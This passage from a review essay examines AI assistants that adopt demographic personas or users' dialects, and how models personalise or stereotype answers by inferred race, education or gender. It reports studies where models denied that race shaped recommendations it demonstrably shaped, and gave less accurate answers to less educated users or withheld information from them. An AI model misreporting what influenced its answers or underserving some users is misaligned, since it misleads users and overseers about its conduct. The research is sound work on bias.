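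The ratings are still useful. If users say that a character insults them, as some said of Ebony, that is a harm in itself, and only users can report it. They are also the right judges of whether it represents them in Pitkin's symbolic sense. But to find out whether an assistant is actually culturally competent, someone has to check its answers. Several women in the Ebony study said they would look for an explanation of the environmental, economic and systemic reasons why more Black women die of breast cancer, instead of the statistic alone, which would leave readers to suspect some flaw in Black women.

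Even proof that personas make users more likely to act on advice would support using them only when the advice is nearly always right. The Ebony team wrote its script with community members to prevent misinformation, so users had almost no wrong advice to follow, and trusting the script more would almost always help them.

Whether greater trust helps a user depends on how often the model is right. In the earlier formula, suppose that a persona makes the user trust everything the model writes a little more, raising both *a* and *b*, the chances of following right and wrong advice, by 0.05. Suppose also that acting on wrong advice does five times as much harm as acting on right advice does good. If the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, the user gains 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.02. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, she loses 0.01.

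A 2026 survey of employees, cited by Dolan, gives some reason to expect *b* to rise. Employees who trusted an AI system more also intended to rely on it more and reported putting less effort into evaluating decisions themselves. The survey shows only an association and did not involve personas, but putting less effort into evaluation could let a wrong answer through.

An experiment could test this directly by giving minority users the same answers, some of them wrong, from an assistant whose persona matches their demographic group, one whose persona doesn't, and one with no persona. It would then record which answers the users acted on. None of the health studies could do this, because their scripts contained no wrong answers.

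## What happens when an assistant speaks the user's dialect

The health assistants mainly matched their users by face and name. An assistant can also match its users' sociolect, the way of speaking associated with their social group. Most of the studies below concern African American English (AAE). *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of Black Americans speak it.

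AAE has its own grammatical rules. "She be working late" means she regularly works late, so it can be true on an evening when she is at home. "I done finished my homework" stresses that the homework is complete.

An assistant that uses the user's dialect can signal a shared identity in every sentence, whereas the user may stop noticing a profile picture after the first message. The Black constituents Mansbridge describes used dialect, among other signals, to judge whether a legislator had lived as they had. The Black doctors in Oakland made a difference only once they started talking to patients, so a designer might hope to get the same effect by having an assistant copy how patients speak.

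### Two assistants, one in each dialect

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested whether people accept more help from an assistant that uses their sociolect. They recruited 498 Black Americans who often use AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who often use Queer slang, much of which comes from drag and from Black Queer culture. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant watched a short video, such as a card trick during which the performers' shirts change colour.
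2. They got ten hard questions about its details, such as how many rings the woman was wearing.
3. For each question, they read the beginning of an assistant's suggestion and chose either to use it or to work out the answer themselves.
4. They rated the assistant, then repeated the task with another video and another assistant.

One assistant wrote in standard English and the other in the participant's sociolect, and the order varied. GPT-4 had written the sociolect versions in advance. For Queer slang speakers, "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's..." became "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's...". For AAE speakers, "Certainly, it's more likely it's..." became "Fa sho, it's prolly gon' be...".

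The researchers predicted that both groups would do better with the sociolect assistant on six measures: reliance, trust, satisfaction, frustration, social presence (the feeling of being in touch with someone) and preference. The table gives the results for the 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who said that the sociolect assistant "definitely" used the sociolect and the other did not use it at all. The effect size *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

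| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions in standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Accepted suggestions in the sociolect | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Trust | Higher for standard English (*d* = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.22) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
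| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher for Queer slang (0.23) |
| Preferred assistant | 70% chose standard English | Evenly split |

Only one of the 12 predictions was confirmed, that Queer slang speakers would feel more social presence with the assistant that used their slang. Six results were significant in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The assistant's dialect had a small effect on reliance. AAE speakers accepted 3.5 more suggestions per hundred when the assistant used standard English (*p* = 0.03), and Queer slang speakers accepted 2.5 more (*p* = 0.09). Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the two are too similar to suggest that the groups differ in reliance. The groups clearly differ in which assistant they preferred.

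### What people wrote

When explaining their choice, AAE speakers most often described the standard English assistant as easy to understand (16 per cent of comments) or suitably formal (12 per cent). About 9 per cent said that the AAE assistant resonated with them, and one wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking". Others said it sounded "like a joke", and one disliked the thought that somebody who wasn't Black might have programmed it.

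Some participants objected to AAE itself. One said the standard English assistant sounded "like an intelligent being", while the AAE assistant didn't seem to know "proper English". Someone who felt mocked by the AAE assistant would also have chosen standard English, but for nearly the opposite reason. A company that saw only the 70 per cent figure couldn't tell whether its users disliked the imitation or looked down on the dialect.

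Queer slang speakers were more enthusiastic. Nearly a third of their comments expressed pleasure at the slang ("I enjoy being called diva!"), while 7 per cent called it exaggerated and 5 per cent disrespectful. One speaker pointed out that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". The even split in preferences therefore hides strong feelings on both sides, much as the average ratings of Ebony did.

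### Why the predictions failed

Basoah and colleagues based their predictions on research in which warm or human-like wording made people trust a machine more. But a sociolect also implies that the speaker belongs to a group. The researchers suggest that AAE speakers saw the assistant as claiming an identity it couldn't have, and that people have come to expect standard English from software. They think Queer slang caused less offence because people usually learn it later in life, whereas many AAE speakers grow up speaking AAE with their families.

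The test sentences may also explain part of the difference. The Queer slang versions changed only the greeting and kept the statement of confidence word for word. The AAE versions rewrote both, changing "I'm fairly certain it's" to "kinda certain it's". Some AAE speakers may have trusted the assistant less because it sounded less sure.

The experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant appropriately, accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, because every suggestion broke off before the answer. The researchers left the answers out so that participants couldn't judge whether they were plausible. The researchers also told participants that they would earn points for accepting a correct suggestion and none for working out the answer alone, which probably raised acceptance of both assistants.

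The earlier formula, *u*(2*q* − 1), uses *u*, the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, and *q*, the chance that the suggestion is right. The experiment measures only *u*. Suppose the AAE speakers had received complete answers and accepted them at the same rates. If 90 per cent of the answers were right, the standard English assistant would be worth 0.58 to them and the AAE assistant 0.55. If only 40 per cent were right, the values would be −0.144 and −0.137, so users would lose slightly less with the AAE assistant, which they trusted less.

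Ratings again predicted behaviour poorly. The correlation between trust and acceptance ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, so trust accounted for less than a sixth of the variation in acceptance. Although Queer slang speakers felt more social presence with the slang assistant, they did not accept more of its suggestions.

### Written dialect and a Black voice

Finch and colleagues tested longer conversations, using 100 ready-made dialogues, 20 each from customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. They told Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE, in the manner of a middle-aged woman, while keeping the content the same. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and often used it rated the results.

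The standard English version scored best on every characteristic, with large leads on trustworthiness and on how well the chatbot's speech suited its role. The heavy dialect version generally scored worst. In one dialogue, a student struggles with word problems in maths. The original tutor offers "a couple of tricks that might help". In Claude's heavy version, the tutor says "Listen up sis" and promises to "break it down real simple fo' you". The light version is closer to standard English but still opens with "Baby", although the prompt had warned against that word. Raters also remarked that most of the models sounded like a young man.

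The results were different for speech. Finch and colleagues turned the dialogues into audio, modeled the chatbot's voice on a recording of a Black woman from Atlanta, and asked eight students to rate the results. The highest-rated version used this voice with standard English wording. It scored higher than a standard American voice reading the same words on measures such as comfort, similarity to the listener and suitability for the role. With light dialect, the chatbot still scored higher than the standard American voice on warmth and similarity, but with heavy dialect it again scored poorly.

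So a Black voice may appeal to listeners even if the grammar stays the same. This makes sense because many Black Americans speak standard English, and a person's voice can suggest their background in any dialect. But the improvements were modest, and each voice came from a single speaker, so the eight raters may just have found one woman's voice more pleasant. They also listened to other people's conversations instead of having their own.

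Finch and colleagues pooled the ratings from all five settings, so their results don't show whether people mind dialect more from a doctor than from a companion. A survey by Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, suggests that the setting matters. They asked 104 Black Americans which English they would want from AI in seven situations, including customer service, an online course and text messages. Respondents mostly wanted either standard English or an option to switch, though they were more open to AAE in casual situations. They preferred standard English for email, but were more willing to have the model automatically detect and match their dialect in text messages, where it would be finishing their own sentences.

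### Being understood without being imitated

An assistant can understand a dialect without speaking it. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT. Many complained that the tools failed to recognise their words and names. One expected autocorrect to suggest "flake" for "fleek", slang for something that looks exactly right. Another hated the red line under her name. She felt the software was correcting her in a private space, on words her own community had created.

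The participants then spent three minutes writing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue it in the same style. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another compared it to the way Black characters talk in "old 70's movies" and called it "almost disrespectful". She was uncomfortable with a machine repeating her community's language to her.

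A few participants wanted AI to use AAE. One thought it would make the tools more inclusive, and even the woman who disliked ChatGPT's continuation said an assistant should perhaps answer in AAE when necessary, if it could avoid stereotypes. Several also valued the tools for making their emails sound more professional. The study had only 13 participants, ten of them graduates, so it can't show how common each view is. ChatGPT was also writing as the participant, which may feel more intrusive than an assistant using AAE in its own replies.

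Chatbots today already answer AAE in standard English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote the same requests in several kinds of English and measured how far the replies moved towards each one. They call their measure the convergence ratio:

convergence = (dialect in replies to dialect requests − dialect in replies to standard requests) / (dialect in dialect requests − dialect in standard requests)

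"Dialect" here means the percentage of possible places in which a dialect feature appears. In an invented example, requests in African American English use these features in 60 per cent of possible places, the replies to them in 6 per cent, and standard English requests and their replies in none. The ratio of the difference between replies to the difference between requests is then 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. A ratio of 0 means that the user's dialect makes no difference to the dialect in the reply, and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do.

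Across five commercial chatbots, the ratio for AAE was at most 0.009. For British spelling it was between 0.09 and 0.21, so a Londoner who writes "colour" may see "colour" in the reply. For some varieties, including British English, Kou and colleagues counted features per 100 words instead. The models they tested could still produce AAE. When asked to reply in the user's variety, one open model used AAE features at 57 per cent of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1 per cent by default.

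A standard English reply fits what most of the interviewees wanted, as long as the model has understood the question. This doesn't mean they get equally good answers. But the result for British spelling weakens the argument that neutrality explains why assistants use standard English, since they adapt to some users' English more than to others'.

### Would a better imitation help?

Supporters of matching can reply that these users rejected bad imitations, and some of the test material was bad. In the video experiment, a question about the colour of a watch got the answer "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be...". The word "be" doesn't fit the rule described above, because the question is about one watch on one occasion. Basoah and colleagues had kept only phrases that at least four out of five raters identified as AAE, but they recruited raters from all backgrounds. The check therefore selected phrases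 that people in general recognise as AAE, which may favour stereotyped phrases over what AAE speakers actually say.

Sandoval and colleagues got better imitations by including examples of authentic AAE in the prompt. They had three models continue the words of Black interviewees, then asked Black Americans to rate these continuations and the real ones without knowing which were real. The study had 228 raters in total, and the scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

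| Source of the continuation | Contains AAE features | Sounds like something a Black American would say | Sounds like mockery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interviewee | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the real transcripts, which is good evidence that a model can write AAE that most readers don't find insulting. However, the models scored higher than real Black speakers on sounding Black, which could also be a sign of exaggeration. The transcripts contained awkward annotations, such as laughter markers, which may have lowered the interviewees' scores. When the models continued Twitter posts instead, raters leaned slightly towards calling Llama's versions mockery (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real posts).

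Even a perfect imitation of an interviewee might be the wrong way for an assistant to talk. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a test in which native speakers of several dialects compared replies written in a user's style with replies written in a style meant for an assistant. They often described the user's style as natural for a person but too informal for an assistant. For some dialects, they greatly preferred the assistant's style in 68 per cent of comparisons, and for another in only 9 per cent. Both kinds of reply were in dialect, so disliking the user's style doesn't mean wanting standard English.

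The quality of the imitation therefore explains some of the dislike, but probably not all of it. In the study by Finch and colleagues, raters found light AAE about as inoffensive as standard English but scored it lower on trust and suitability. People in Sandoval and colleagues' survey chose standard English for formal situations, though they were only imagining an assistant and so weren't reacting to a particular bad imitation. Their answers may reflect long experience of discrimination against people who use AAE at work, and could change if that experience changed.

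Kou and colleagues studied how a model trained to use dialect can easily use too much. When they rewarded a small model for replying in AAE or Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), it also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English. Its Singlish replies contained between 1.1 and 9.5 times as much of the trained dialect as the users' messages. They then trained it on pairs of replies that penalised too little dialect, too much dialect, and any dialect for users who hadn't used it. The model moved closer to its users' dialect without a detectable increase in dialect for standard English speakers.

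That experiment measured the text but not how people reacted to it. Kou and colleagues leave a dialect's speakers to decide whether they want such replies. The switch that many of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents wanted would let each user decide. It would also keep the assistant from answering one casual sentence in a dialect the user never asked for.

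## What happens when the model knows or guesses who the user is

An assistant must learn something about a user before it can match her dialect or face, and that knowledge can change its answers even if the assistant has no persona. Personalisation means changing answers to suit what a model knows or infers about the user. Some of it is useful, since a vegetarian wants different recipes from a meat-eater. But a Black patient and a White patient with the same symptoms usually need the same advice about whether to see a doctor.

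### How a model learns who someone is

Users sometimes state their identity. A model can also pick up hints from a name, a dialect, the organisations a user mentions or earlier conversations. Some chatbots keep such details for later, as ChatGPT does with its Memory feature. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that the most common Memory entry was the user's name. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time. Users can delete entries or turn the feature off.

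In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise these hints. They added one hint at a time to requests for advice and asked three models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, the newest of the three.

| Hint | Example | How often GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black |
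|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A memory entry describing the user as a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A memory entry giving the name Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% |
| Earlier chats | A real conversation with a Black user | Under 2% |

If a company tailored its assistant using the model's guesses about users' race, it would fail to identify most of its Black users, and asking users directly would work much better.

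A hint about a user's identity can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't recognise it. OLMo-2 never inferred from African American English (AAE) that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than that of either of the other two models. Average outcomes rose by 4 and 8 per cent in two tasks and fell by 8 per cent in the third. The model was apparently reacting to the wording itself, so a developer can't prevent unequal treatment just by checking that a model doesn't infer users' race.

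### Universities and neighbourhoods

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examines how a user's identity affects the recommendations chatbots give. In its opening example, a high school student asks which universities to consider. When the student says nothing about race, the chatbot suggests prestigious institutions. When the student says they are Black, it suggests historically Black colleges. Its list also reflects the student's apparent race when the student only mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

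The full experiment used seven models from 2024 and about 120,000 artificial requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated that the user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Others hinted at the user's race through dialect or things people associate with a group, and some gave no sign. The researchers also varied details such as test scores and budgets. They then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in government statistics and averaged the figures for each list. They also asked the model whether the user's race had influenced its choices.

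When a user who wasn't White had stated their race, the models nearly always acknowledged that it influenced their answers. When the request only hinted at race, they acknowledged this at most 7.7 per cent of the time. The next table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No sign of race in the request | Model denied using race | Model admitted using race |
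|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The recommendations shifted even when the models denied it, though by much less. Such a denial, like Liv's replies about its makers, is poor evidence of what happened. The middle column may include some requests that stated a race, so hints alone may have caused a smaller rise than the column shows. Dialect had a minimal effect on its own, and most of the effect of hints came from references to organisations, hobbies and the like.

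The models also justified their choices differently for different groups. When the requests differed only in dialect, the explanations emphasised part-time work more for Black students and lenient admissions more for Hispanic students. When students stated their race, the models told Asian students more about science and engineering programmes and Black students more about agricultural ones. Some historically Black colleges began as agricultural colleges, which may partly explain the last difference, but the emphasis is still odd when a student hasn't mentioned farming.

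White users got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default serves White users better, because others have to disclose more to get recommendations that fit them. This assumes that a neighborhood or university fits a user better when more people from the user's own group live or study there. Some users would agree, but others care mainly about rent or the quality of the chemistry department. The experiment had no real users, so it couldn't check what they prefer.

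### Different hints, different conclusions

A study that signals users' identities only through names might find that a model treats everyone alike, while one that states the identities finds large gaps. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten user profiles, each defined by a gender, a race or an age. Each profile was conveyed in six ways: a name in the system prompt or the user's message, a stated identity in either place, and earlier conversations written by real people or by a model. Seven models then answered 1,666 questions about health, law, benefits, salaries, politics and personal disputes.

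The gaps between groups varied much more across the six methods than the answers themselves did. Answers under one method correlated with answers under another at 0.91 to 0.96, mostly because of the questions, since a model will tell almost anyone with chest pain to see a doctor. But out of 24 comparisons between groups, 20 showed a statistically significant gap when users stated their identity in their own message, 9 when the model saw a real person's earlier conversations, and only 1 when the system prompt contained a name. Each method had the same number of answers, so sample size doesn't explain the difference.

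Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may interpret a stated identity as a request for a tailored answer. They consider real conversations the most natural of the six methods, so studies that rely on statements like "I am a Black woman" probably exaggerate how much identity affects ordinary chats. To signal identity through names, the researchers chose ones for which 90 per cent of holders in North Carolina's voter records belonged to the intended group. An assistant that matched its persona to such a name would still be wrong for about one user in ten, and most names are less distinctive.

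Tonneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 14.8 million prompts. They chose questions about health, salaries and legal rights where race should not affect the answer. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with one hint of the user's race and less favourable answers with another. A researcher who used only one hint would have got a different result from the majority of hints about a third of the time.

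GPT-5.2's advice on seeing a doctor and on legal rights did not detectably depend on whether it took the user to be Black or White. But it advised users it took to be Black to ask for salaries about $1,240 higher than it advised for users it took to be White. So the differences don't always disadvantage minority users, though a higher figure isn't necessarily better advice for someone about to negotiate.

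### Does anyone get worse help?

An answer that changes with the user's name can still be a good one. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI looked for differences in quality by replaying the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different names attached. GPT-4o then compared the answers without being shown which name went with each.

Random variation can be mistaken for stereotyping in such comparisons. Suppose a chatbot asked about "ECE" projects chooses at random between early childhood education and electrical engineering. A quarter of the time, a woman will get education and a man engineering, which looks like a harmful stereotype. Another quarter of the time, they will get the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reverse cases from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives a net rate of zero in this example.

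OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found no significant difference in response quality between names that suggested different genders or races. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent overall, though GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 per cent when users asked for a story. The rates for race were mostly lower but less certain. GPT-4o agreed with human raters about gender stereotypes more than 90 per cent of the time, and less often about racial ones.

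This is reassuring about names but provides little evidence about other hints, because the user's message stayed the same. Names also produced the fewest gaps in Weeber and colleagues' comparison. OpenAI later ran a version of the test on GPT-5.6 with more than 600 difficult prompts, but compared only male and female names.

Education and fluency in English may matter more than names. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that models gave less accurate answers to users with less formal education or weaker English, and the least accurate answers to users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The paper suggests that training on people's preferences may have led the models to give such users less accurate answers. Those models are now outdated, and neither Tonneau and colleagues nor Weeber and colleagues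 varied education or fluency, so their newer results don't show whether the problem persists.

In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) varied the education, language, housing, insurance and religion mentioned in the prompt. They took 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients from a US government database and asked two models whether each side effect would happen. In the role of a general practitioner, ChatGPT-4o was right 76.3 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned a person experiencing homelessness, and 51.8 per cent when it mentioned a homeowner. A small medical model in the role of a patient scored 73.8 per cent for someone who hadn't finished high school and 43.4 per cent for someone with a postgraduate degree.

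Every entry in the database describes a reported side effect, so the right answer was always yes, and a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The models scored higher for homeless and less educated people only because they predicted side effects more often for those groups, which doesn't mean that homeless people get better advice.

The prompt also encouraged the models to change their answers by stating that the answer was yes without the background information, then telling them to re-evaluate the case with it. The models invented reasons, such as that part-time workers are less likely to develop mastitis because they have more time for self-care. The experiment shows that models can be prompted to treat an irrelevant fact as relevant, but not how often they do so when a patient mentions her job in passing.

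Weeber and colleagues found clearer evidence that models give some users worse help. When the researchers used some of their methods to present the user as non-binary, the models were more than 5 percentage points less accurate than for men at checking medical claims and at judging who was at fault in a dispute. Giving the assistant itself a persona led to a similar loss, but here the users had only described themselves.

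### Prejudice against a dialect

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated African Americans with fairly positive traits when a prompt mentioned race, but still made negative judgments about people who wrote in African American English (AAE). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes this as covert racism and reports that the gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training seems to have changed what the models said about African Americans without changing how they judged AAE. The paper also reports that AAE makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it.

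Newer models still show this prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 35 short texts in both standard English and African American English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for AAE | Models with a change in this direction |
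|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Written by an educated person? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Someone to hire? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The result for professional tone partly reflects convention, since many speakers of African American English (AAE) prefer standard English for formal emails, but that doesn't justify judging the writer less intelligent. The effect may be smaller for real users, because Törnberg applied AAE features systematically and most people's messages contain fewer of them.

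Names had the opposite effect on hiring ratings. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for, but not the less visible one.

Other studies also found that dialect bias persists. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the bias was worse when a model directly compared tweets in the two dialects, and that extra training reduced it for only some traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives in housing contexts.

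In all these tests, the models judged people rather than helping them. An assistant that judges a user to be poorly educated might simplify an explanation or leave out an option, but nobody has shown how often this happens. The user would find this hard to notice, because chatbots normally reply to AAE in standard English and she sees only the answer she gets. Giving the assistant a Black persona might not help, because the model would still associate her dialect with the same traits.

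### Telling personalisation from stereotyping

For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's answers to prompts that mentioned a man, a woman, a non-binary person or a person with no stated gender. One story about a non-binary person buying a car described the car's versatility as "a reflection of their fluid identity". Non-binary participants often found such portrayals condescending or stereotyped. Participants suggested that ChatGPT ask clarifying questions and be more open about how it produces its answers.

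Four questions can help to separate personalisation that people want from stereotyping:

1. Did the user ask for it?
2. Is the identity relevant to the question?
3. Does the assistant disclose that it has adapted the answer?
4. Can the user refuse the adaptation?

Two students with the same grades and budget might ask where to apply to university. Amara says she is Black and wants plenty of Black classmates. Joy says nothing about her race but mentions volunteering for a charity that mainly works in Black neighbourhoods.

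| | Amara | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it? | Yes | No |
| Relevant? | Yes, she made it a criterion | Unknown, since the model would be guessing both her race and her wishes |
| Disclosed? | Easily, by noting which universities meet her criterion | Probably not, judging by the 2024 models |
| Can she refuse? | Yes, by dropping the criterion | Only if she finds out |

Historically Black colleges belong on Amara's list. For Joy, the assistant should start from her grades, budget and interests, and could offer to consider the make-up of the student body too. This gives her the same option as Amara without the assistant guessing her race.

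A tailored answer can be appropriate even when the user doesn't ask for one. Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack in women. An assistant that knows the user is a woman should mention this even if she only asked about her stomach. But users who mention their identity aren't necessarily asking for a tailored answer. A user who introduces herself as Hispanic and then asks whether a vitamin cures colds needs the same answer as anyone else.

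Disclosure is the hardest condition to meet, because a model's explanation of what influenced its answer is unreliable. A list of what the system has stored about a user is more trustworthy, and the user can correct it. But deleting a stored name doesn't stop a model from reacting to the dialect of the user's next message. Developers would have to test for that by sending the same request in different dialects and comparing the answers.

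Even personalisation that meets all four conditions can be done badly. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini recommended contained more than half. A user looking for a Black neighbourhood would have learned about very few from Llama.

The same questions apply to choosing an assistant's persona. A clinic that offers patients a menu of assistants, including one with no persona, lets them ask for or refuse an assistant that matches their demographic group. If it instead shows a Black nurse's face to every patient named Lakisha, it is acting on a guess about race that the patient may never learn about, and it can't tell from her name whether she wanted a match.

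## Whether cultural knowledge needs a persona

A patient who picks a Black nurse persona from a clinic's menu of assistants may expect it to know about conditions that affect Black women and to take her pain seriously. A persona adds no medical knowledge to a model, and a developer can instruct any assistant to be respectful. An assistant with no assigned identity might therefore provide much of what she hoped for.

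Some people already try to get culturally relevant answers from ordinary chatbots. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States. One participant, Tonya, found that answers about her diabetes seemed neutral but did not relate to her as a Black person. She now begins such questions with "As a Black person" and mentions her disability to get answers that suit her better, but she does not ask the model to take on an identity.

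The 18 Black adults in the workshops for *Promise or Peril?* were cautiously optimistic that health AI could offer fairer second opinions, which is a different hope from wanting the AI to resemble them.

### Marking the answers

Cultural competence can mean that an answer gets the facts about the group's circumstances right, offers relevant options, and makes no false assumptions about the user. A reader can check these three things in the answer, whereas perceived cultural competence depends on the user's impression. The table applies the three checks to an invented question from a Black woman about diabetes testing.

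| Check | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Explains that sickle cell trait, which is more common among Black people, can distort some versions of a standard blood test | Presents the test as equally reliable for everyone |
| Options | Suggests asking the clinic about a test that the trait doesn't affect | Suggests only repeating the same test |
| Assumptions | Asks what she usually eats | Tells her to cut down on soul food she never mentioned |

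Marking such answers well takes both doctors and Black patients. A doctor can check the facts and options but might overlook an assumption that a Black patient would notice at once, and the patient might never have heard of the problem with the blood test.

Knowing a user's identity doesn't guarantee a competent answer. Nicole, a blind participant in the same focus groups, gave an AI tool a screenshot of a form and asked which items were selected. It answered that they were the ones with red check marks. Nicole said she sometimes has to remind AI that she is blind. An instruction to name each selected item would deal with the problem directly, though telling the tool to play a blind person might also help.

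### Two assistants made for Black users

ChatBlackGPT, launched by Erin Reddick, is one of several chatbots that Black entrepreneurs have built for Black and brown communities, according to RetailWire. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) compared it with ChatGPT on 271 travel questions from CultureBank, a collection of cultural practices described online. The researchers read and labelled the answers to only four prompts by hand. Johnson and colleagues cite the study as preliminary evidence that ChatBlackGPT can give Black users culturally informed answers.

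Travel is a sensible subject for such a test because a Black tourist may want to know how a town treats Black visitors, which a general guide might leave out. But four prompts are far too few to show how often an assistant makes mistakes. If one in five of ChatBlackGPT's answers contained a false assumption, a random sample of four would include no such answers about 41 per cent of the time.

The study also compared two whole products, so it can't show whether a difference came from ChatBlackGPT's sources, its instructions or any persona it has. It didn't measure whether travellers made better plans, either. The researchers intended to follow it with a survey of Black adults, interviews, and workshops where Black users would try ChatBlackGPT. A recruitment form for the interviews, *Pre-Screening Survey*, is online, but no results appear to have been published.

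Latimer, a similar assistant, adds African American historical and cultural data to a model from Meta, according to CDO Magazine (2023). HubSpot reported that the African studies scholar Molefi Kete Asante led the search for material, working with historically Black universities and Black media companies.

Latimer's founder, John Pasmore, complained to RetailWire that ChatGPT names Leonardo da Vinci and Michelangelo when asked about the most important artists in "our culture", and nobody from Africa, India or China. A persona might draw out more of the information about African artists already in the model, but only new sources can add artists missing from its training data. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Latimer's sources lead to better answers.

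### Playing a native speaker

Someone who wants advice that suits a Korean family could tell a model to answer as a native Korean speaker, or could simply ask in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the two give the same advice. They took 600 questions about friends, relationships, family and work from an English-language advice forum and put them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages other than English, they compared two methods:

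1. In the persona condition, the model read the question in English and answered in English as a native speaker of the other language.
2. In the language condition, the model read a translation of the question and answered in that language. The researchers then had the answer translated into English so that they could compare the two.

One question was about a boyfriend who responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to". The answer written in Korean suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". The Korean persona's answer warned him that if he couldn't listen, "we're not solving anything".

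Across all the questions, responses with personas contained more friendly and supportive words. But their advice was less concrete, showed less consideration for the other person's feelings, and was less helpful for solving the problem, planning what to do and thinking through the consequences. The decline in quality was greatest for questions about friends and work.

In a separate test, the models had to choose one of three actions. One of these, "redirect", covers responses such as finding a mediator, seeking a compromise or raising the matter another way.

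| Recommended action | English, no persona | English, native-speaker persona | The other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
| Disengage | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

Answering in another language made the models 5.3 points less likely to recommend confrontation. The persona produced only about a third of that change. With a Korean persona, a model answering in English would mostly have given its usual English advice in friendlier words, rather than the advice it gives in Korean.

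Won and Hu found similar results when they varied the method. On a smaller set of questions, two other wordings of the persona instruction also produced less practical guidance than the language condition. The original personas still produced less when the researchers kept only the best translations. GPT-4o had scored the advice, and scores from a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, differed in the same direction for seven of eight types of guidance.

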